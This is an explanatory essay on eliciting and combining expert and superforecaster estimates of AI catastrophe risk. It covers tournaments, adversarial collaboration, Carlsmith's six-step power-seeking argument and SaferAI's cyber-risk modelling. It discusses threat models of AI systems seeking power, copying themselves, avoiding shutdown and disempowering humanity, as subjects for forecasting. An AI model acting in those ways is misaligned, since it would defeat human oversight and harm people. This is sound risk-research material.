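Experts can also agree in public while disagreeing in private. John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) describes a panel of geneticists at the US National Academy of Sciences who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation for a 1956 report. They disagreed a good deal about what dose was safe but endorsed a single position, which was joint acceptance in Gilbert's sense.

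According to Miller's summary, Beatty found two reasons why the geneticists hid their disagreement. They thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty, and they feared that if they appeared divided, physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety. The geneticists may have been right that they knew more about inherited damage than physicists did, but hiding how much they disagreed made it harder for anyone to judge how far that knowledge went.

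The geneticists may not have written the panel's report to the public. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, cite letters by four panelists as evidence that a third party wrote it. They are critics of the panel, so their wider conclusions deserve some caution, but the letters are a reason not to assume that the people named on a report wrote it.

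There is no evidence that the participants in Singapore hid anything comparable, but outsiders couldn't tell if they had, because the contents pages of both editions list no section for comments or dissent. In an abstract about the IPCC in *Consensus*, Beatty (2018) notes that consensus often means only that nobody openly objects, which leaves unsaid how far each member agrees. Somebody who thought an item on the Singapore agenda was a waste of money had little reason to object, since including it had no downside. The planning committee also gave everyone the same draft. It would have learned more about participants' views by first asking each of them for a separate list of priorities.

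### What statements and agendas are good for

The best defense of the extinction statement is that its organizers offered it to make severe AI risks easier to discuss, not as proof that AI is likely to kill everyone. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the Center explains that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement, also expresses hope that it will make the subject more acceptable to debate.

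Signatures are good evidence that many informed people are worried. Each verified signature supports that claim directly, even if all the signers got the idea from Russell. A young researcher who wants to study extinction risk can point to the list to show that the concern is respectable. The statement supports nothing stronger than that, though its organizers sometimes implied more. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", but signatures can't establish how high the stakes are.

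The call to ban superintelligence has a similar defense. Its signatories are demanding a policy, and people can reasonably support the same policy for different reasons, as voters do. Bannon and Hinton can both want a ban without agreeing on how AI might go wrong. But a politician would be misusing the 50,000 signatures by citing them as scientific evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

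A research agenda also requires less agreement than a forecast. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both want better tests for whether AI systems deceive their users. The Singapore organizers were right to look for agreement on research. Agreement is harder to reach when money is short, because the person who says 1% may prefer to spend it on preventing fraud. The summary of the 2026 edition lists research for seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but doesn't rank them, so it offers little help in deciding what to fund.

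### Two rival camps list what they share

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) takes another approach. It is a joint paper by people who had published two very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects will spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. The joint paper explains how far apart the two sides are before listing what they agree on.

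They agree, among other things, that researchers don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. They also want developers to be more open, outside auditors to check them, and governments to be able to track what they do. Most of these points are recommendations that make sense under both views of the future, like the rules in the *Science* paper that take effect only if AI reaches certain capabilities.

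Five people wrote the piece, but their agreement is more informative than that of many like-minded signers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are skeptical of the more dramatic forecasts, so they had good reason to object if they thought the *AI 2027* authors were exaggerating how hard it is to make AI safe. The piece also can't easily mislead readers about how much its authors agree. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the *AI 2027* side's response to six of the other side's claims, disputing, for example, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals.

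The two camps still share a limitation, because all five authors work on AI. They can speak with some authority about whether training makes AI systems safe. But their agreement that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good is an opinion on economics, and a labor economist might have added conditions to it.

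## Forecasting tournaments that bring AI specialists and generalists together

*Common Ground* lists what its two camps of authors already agreed on. In a forecasting tournament, people who disagree put numbers on their disagreement and earn rewards for arguing well. The largest one on threats to human survival is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so the participants' estimates of AI risk are now out of date. Their debate is still worth studying, because AI specialists and skilled generalists have rarely spent months trying to change each other's minds.

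### Who took part and how

In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for money to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a table of his estimates of the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger points out that many people cite these estimates, although they come from one person who is not a specialist in all of these subjects. He and Tetlock wanted to know what a large group of specialists thought, and whether people with a good forecasting record agreed with them.

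The tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate change, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had earned the title mostly by predicting short-run events such as elections and the price of gold. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the two totals the other way round, but her own table contains answers from 88 superforecasters.)

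The participants worked through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone and explained them.
2. Superforecasters joined teams with other superforecasters, and experts joined teams with experts from all the fields. They discussed their forecasts and could revise them.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more.

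Everyone had to estimate the risk from every source, so a climate scientist also had to judge the risk from AI. Participants then answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and together they wrote more than five million words.

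The organizers paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. They could also check the accuracy of forecasts for dates up to 2030 once those dates arrived. Waiting was impractical for later dates such as 2100, so for those they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer.

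### How far apart the groups were

By the organizers' definitions, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these median estimates from the end of the tournament:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
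| AI extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Hadshar's table leaves out what the specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate thought about AI, so it doesn't show whether people who know other parts of the problem side with the AI specialists or with the generalists. The figures for all causes of disaster do include these specialists. The experts as a whole put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and of a catastrophe at 20%, compared with 1% and 9% for the superforecasters. The nuclear specialists also gave a higher chance of extinction through nuclear war than the superforecasters did, at 0.5% compared with 0.07%.

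The two groups gave almost identical estimates for natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts did not give higher numbers to everything. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts to work from, but no similar record for AI.

### Months of debate, little movement

Before any discussion, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, almost entirely because the specialists lowered their forecasts, while the ratio fell less, from twelve to about eight. Karger gives even this convergence little weight, since news during those months may have reassured the specialists. The peer-reviewed account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and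 colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The quality of the debate varied a lot. Karger remembers exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book as the basis for their forecast and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. That was a reasonable objection, because if several experts repeated Ord's number, their median partly counts Ord several times. In other exchanges, people changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

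The format probably didn't help. People argued in writing online, nobody steered them toward the points they disagreed on, and they didn't have to spend a set number of hours talking. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The participants were also an unusual group. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider extinction risks a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. Selection may also have made superforecasters look slightly more worried than they are, because three of them told Karger that they wouldn't take part since they thought the experts were simply wrong.

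### Twenty-two people look for the cause

In the spring of 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute instead of publishing replies to each other. According to Avital Morris, writing with the Institute, it wanted each side in such projects to show that it understood the other's arguments before rebutting them, and both sides to agree in advance on which near-term events would change their minds.

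The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group's initial median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger reports that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but there was "very little convergence" in their estimates.

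The organizers had hoped the two groups would disagree about the next few years, because it would then soon be possible to tell who was right. They asked participants how they would change their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to even the most informative question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

That question, the most important one to the concerned group, was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought it so unlikely, they expected the question to raise their estimate by only about 0.009 percentage points (1% of 0.9). Another important question for the concerned group was whether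 two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year, perhaps because war would make governments invest heavily in AI.

The researchers had considered four explanations for the dispute: poor engagement between participants, different short-run expectations, different long-run expectations, and different worldviews. Karger thinks the project ruled out the first two and supported the last two. The follow-up later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

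The Institute has since looked for better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and came up with 75 near-term questions whose answers would make the interviewees reconsider the risk.

### What the two sides disagree about

Experts and generalists may still have differed eightfold after months of argument because they never combined what they knew. The tournament's design gives some support to this explanation, because the organizers asked every participant to answer the whole question, including the parts outside their field.

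The arguments Hadshar collected from the teams show how many fields the question involves. Skeptics argued that the millions of people living in remote places would be hard to kill, that humans would defend themselves, and that governments would regulate dangerous systems. Others replied that AI could use biological weapons, and that people would hand critical systems to it because it was so much more efficient. Few of these claims are about machine learning. The biologists also had less opportunity to contribute than they might have. The funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organizers kept catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them only in a survey afterward.

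The other possibility is that both sides knew enough about the parts and disagreed about the joining claim. Several results point this way:

- The median AI specialist expected advanced AI by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050. These are real differences, but small ones next to the gap in risk.
- The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Here the question is what capable AI does to the world, and the groups are about as far apart as they are on catastrophe.
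- After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to change the world as much, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the AI specialists at 6%.
- In the follow-up, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The concerned group gave 88%.

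The third result is the most informative. Among people who answered the later survey, the gap was about ninefold without the assumption and still sixfold with it. If they had disagreed mainly about whether powerful AI was coming, the assumption should have removed most of the gap.

The joining claim therefore seems to explain more of the disagreement than a failure to share knowledge, especially since the 22 people in the follow-up had plenty of time to share what they knew. Superforecasters have shown that they can predict elections, and AI specialists may know how a model will behave, but nobody in either group has a record or practice in judging how powerful AI and human institutions will affect each other. The participants' estimates for different risks also tended to rise and fall together, so part of the dispute may be about how fragile civilization is rather than about AI specifically.

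Both groups in the follow-up expected AI to beat people at nearly everything, but they may have been imagining machines of very different power, as Karger suggests. They also disagreed more about when AI would do terrible harm than about whether it would. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave 30%. A halving of the population along with a large drop in wellbeing, for example, would count as similarly bad. People who think the danger is centuries away may doubt the speed of AI progress after all, which is at least partly a question for machine-learning researchers.

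### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the actual results on four tests of AI:

| What AI achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
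| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The specialists' knowledge helped on this component claim, and superforecasters would have done better by adopting the specialists' forecasts.

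On green technology, however, the specialists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but they were right only about AI. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, in which case the specialists' success with AI was partly luck.

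Across all questions, experts working within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Neither group did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is a good reason to pool forecasts when people's errors differ, but on the four AI tests, nearly everyone had erred in the same direction.

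The most accurate people also did not share a view of the long-run risks, although the researchers had hoped they would. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried people were about AI or anything else.

### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys. The panelists include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the Institute asks members of the public the same questions. The experts don't debate their answers, and according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they have had much less opportunity than the tournament's participants to learn from one another.

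The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on an April and May survey in which experts and superforecasters forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Institute defined this as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at almost all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

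The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success. They thought AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts thought it would by 2030. For the end of 2026, the superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the experts 3.4. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

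In 2022 the superforecasters expected much less of AI than the AI specialists did, and in 2026 they expected slightly more than the panel's experts. The comparison is loose because the people and definitions differ and the panel's experts include economists. But the panel also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. Watching AI improve seems to have done more to bring the groups together on its capabilities and importance than months of argument did in 2022.

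The Institute's June summary gives no estimates of extinction or catastrophe, so it can't show whether that gap has narrowed too. If the dispute is mainly about the joining claim, agreement about AI progress would probably leave much of the gap in place. Asking the panel the same questions about AI catastrophe as in 2022 would be useful.

After the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's first report, a critic noticed that the Institute had presented one question misleadingly. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, not how likely they thought that progress was. The Institute revised both the report and the announcement, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question has a similar design, so its dates are, strictly speaking, forecasts of what panelists will believe.

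### Can anyone earn a record on catastrophes?

Critics of such tournaments can object that accuracy on questions about test scores and hydrogen prices is weak evidence of accuracy on rare catastrophes. The organizers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, had made this point themselves in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), where they wrote that existential risk offers "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

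Even waiting until 2100 would do little to settle which group's forecast was better. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 3%, as the specialists said, or 0.38%, as the superforecasters said. If humanity survives the century, her confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only 50.7%, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

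People are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. Morris notes that they tend to ignore very unlikely events but overrate them when asked to think about them. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 2%, between the estimates of the two expert groups. After the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median answer fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents had apparently picked the lowest number shown, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the new lowest one. Nobody has run this test on the specialists or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the result is a reason to doubt that anyone's forecast of 0.38% is a measurement.

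Karger replies that researchers can study forecasts of rare events whose probability they know. He asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. Such practice could well make people better at using small numbers. They still wouldn't learn from it what to compare AI with, though, because AI lacks the long statistical record that exists for insect stings.

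Reciprocal scoring was meant to help with questions that nobody can settle in time. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI specialists who scored in the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI specialists overall, though there were only five of them in that top group. But the method tests whether someone knows what other people think. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters won mainly by predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

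Predictions of an AI catastrophe depend on narrower claims that will be tested over time. The next large batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) collected conditional forecasts from eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Such forecasts can show who understands the narrower claims. The tournament's follow-up suggests that the answers will do less to settle whether those claims together imply a catastrophe, because the two sides expected so little of the evidence due by 2030 to change their minds.

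Even when nobody can verify the estimates, decision-makers can still use them by working through a decision with the experts' forecasts and again with the superforecasters'. Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, where he weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it would help someone cause a biological catastrophe. He called the tournament the gold standard for estimating that danger, and found that his conclusions depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. The disagreement matters less for some other decisions. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

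## Splitting AI catastrophe into steps and estimating each one

Participants in the 2022 tournament had to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead split one route to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the probabilities. If that method works, organizers can send each step to the people who know most about it.

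### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. He considered AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He gave the following probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier steps come true:

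1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives (80%): people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
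5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): this loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's long-term future.

These estimates multiply to 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without saying which steps he had changed. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

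He relied partly on Open Philanthropy's investigations and other experts' opinions for timelines, as a philosopher probably should. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the last step, although it is the closest to philosophy.

### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report, and 12 reviewers gave probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with a median a little under 3%. The forecasting company Good Judgment also put Carlsmith's questions to a group of superforecasters, whose combined overall estimate in May 2023 was 1%.

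The table compares Carlsmith and the superforecasters with Thorstad and with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
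| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Total they gave | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed about timelines and about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Yet the products of their estimates differ by a factor of about two million, mostly because they disagreed about alignment difficulty (a 750-fold difference) and disempowerment (190-fold). Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power, and doubted that humanity could permanently lose its own. Kokotajlo expected people to respond badly to early warnings, if they got any. Someone trying to settle the dispute can see from the separate estimates that these two steps matter most, but couldn't tell that from the totals alone.

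Reviewers can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave a total of 2%. Wallace gave 10% for the timelines step and 95% for high-impact failures, whereas the engineer gave 90% for timelines and 10% for high-impact failures. If both became certain that powerful systems were coming, Wallace's total would rise about tenfold and the engineer's would hardly change. Wallace wrote his review before ChatGPT came out, and his 10% for timelines now looks much too low.

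The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and less worried about the last three. Their figures imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but they expected people to contain it. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that this step is largely a matter of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. That is a reasonable objection, and splitting the argument into steps lets readers use other experts' estimates for this one. Three philosophers among the reviewers, Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, gave it 98%, 80% and 90%. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with 90% would raise the product of their steps from 0.2% to 0.5%.

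Carlsmith split the question into steps, but nobody assembled an estimate by giving each step to reviewers with the relevant expertise. Each reviewer worked through the whole argument, so philosophers forecast progress in machine learning, and a software engineer judged what would count as a catastrophe.

### What an expert on a late step has to imagine

Suppose someone did send each step to a specialist. Machine-learning researchers could take timelines and alignment difficulty, economists incentives, and political scientists disempowerment. Multiplying their answers gives the right result only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

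P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A political scientist who estimates disempowerment therefore can't rely only on how governments handle crises today. She has to imagine that companies have deployed AI systems that plan, seek power and have already done a trillion dollars of damage. How governments would cope depends on what such systems can do, which is a question for machine-learning researchers. They can describe this scenario to her, but her estimate is then limited by how accurate their description is and how well she understands it.

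Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile world, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and in a robust world each has a 10% chance. Three specialists who consider only their own steps will each say 50%, and the organizer will multiply these to get 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because if the first step happens, the world is probably fragile. The chance of the second step then rises to 82%, and the chance of the third, if the first two happen, rises to 89%.

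Each specialist was right about their own step taken alone. The organizer made a mistaken joining claim by assuming that the steps were unrelated. An early step can also make later ones less likely, as when a frightening failure might lead governments to ban dangerous systems. Somebody has to know which effect is stronger to combine the answers correctly.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

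Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that such estimates can come out too low because of an error he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. If someone gives each of ten steps 90% because 99% feels overconfident, the combined probability is about 35% instead of about 90%.

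Another problem is that a catastrophe might happen even if some of the steps don't. For example, Carlsmith notes that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining a risk narrowly makes the estimate smaller and can give readers a false sense of security.

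Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". He thinks the argument is structured backward, because humanity's survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities of those things, as Carlsmith does with the steps to catastrophe, might give a low chance of survival.

Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, and that using fewer steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of humanity being fine. He acknowledges that these are weak tests because by then he was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

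Kokotajlo's answers fit the objection, because he gave a total of 65% but his estimates for the steps multiply to 44%. Most other reviewers' totals match the product of their estimates, but perhaps only because they got the totals by multiplying. An organizer can learn more by asking people for the total before they see the steps, then asking anyone whose total differs from the product of their estimates to explain why.

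### When a panel accepts every step and rejects the conclusion

Even people who reason perfectly can contradict themselves as a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three panelists agree that there will be a catastrophe if, and only if, three claims are all true:

| Panelist | Powerful AI will be built | Firms will deploy it carelessly | Governments will fail to stop it | Catastrophe |
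|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Economist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Political scientist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panelist is consistent, because each rejects a different claim and therefore the conclusion. But the panel accepts each of the three claims by two votes to one and unanimously rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it gives everyone an equal say and treats every claim the same way.

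If the panel votes on the claims and accepts what follows, it will predict a catastrophe that none of its members expects. If it votes only on the conclusion, it can't publish its majority views on the claims as reasons. It could instead give up equal votes and let each specialist decide the claim in their own field. In this table, all three specialists say yes on their own subjects, so the panel would again predict a catastrophe. If each "no" had instead come from the specialist on that subject, the majority would have overruled the only competent member on all three claims.

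Letting specialists decide is the most attractive option for the component claims, because it uses what each person knows. But the panel must also agree that these three claims together imply a catastrophe, and none of the three specialists is an obvious authority on that.

Combining probabilities creates a similar problem. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a figure for all six steps. Multiplying the median answer for each step gives about 10%, but the median of the nine totals is 3.5%. For the superforecasters, multiplying the medians gives 0.2%, which is lower than the group's direct answer of 1%. A panel could therefore roughly triple its published risk, or cut it by 80%, by choosing a different method, and few readers would notice. It should at least publish both numbers.

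### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to estimate this way than human extinction, because they happen all the time and researchers have some data on them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they combined the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They broke the chance of success into a probability for each stage of the attack, conditional on the stage before it succeeding.

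They first used data on past attacks to model a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and had a cybersecurity expert check each model. Then they asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. As with Ballantyne's conditional claims, a security expert could answer without predicting when such a system would exist.

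SaferAI collected the answers with a modified version of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymized feedback and controlled interaction. SaferAI's experts gave their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again alone. The discussion gives up some of the protection of anonymity so that the experts can clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree at the end.

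The work is demanding, and few people are qualified for it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) looked for people who knew both AI and the field at risk, and they expect such people to be scarcer in biology than in cybersecurity. For the cyberattack study, the researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The participants covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. Each person had to give 50 estimates for it, with a range and an explanation for each.

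The experts' answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than on probabilities. Disagreement on quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because damage estimates have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having ignored that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

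### What a test score means for a real attack

A smaller pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of why such experts disagree. Seven experts estimated the chance that criminals would succeed at one stage of an attack, after the researchers told them it was 25% without AI. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misread the question. The estimates rose to 30–35% with the AI of the time, and to 40–65% with AI that could solve the hardest test problems.

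The experts had worked in two groups, and much of the spread in their estimates came from differences between the groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other reasoned that test problems are tidy and self-contained while real attacks are messy, so a high test score was weak evidence that AI would help with an attack. Each group had moved toward its own explanation through discussion. If the researchers had run only one group, they might have taken its agreement as evidence that its estimate was right.

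The groups disagreed about what a test score implies about real attacks. A machine-learning researcher knows what the test measures, and a security specialist knows what attackers do, but neither field has an established way to infer one from the other. The claim connecting them is small and falls within a single step. Unlike most such claims about catastrophe, it can be tested experimentally, and Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

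### Simulated experts and missing links

For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI replaced the human panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the one attack that both estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total risk was much smaller. One human expert checked all the model's figures for implausible values.

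The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the five characters may have been too similar. Because all five answers came from one model, they are at best weak confirmation of each other. The researchers are open about this, but someone who sees only the results for nine kinds of attack could easily assume that human specialists had estimated all of them.

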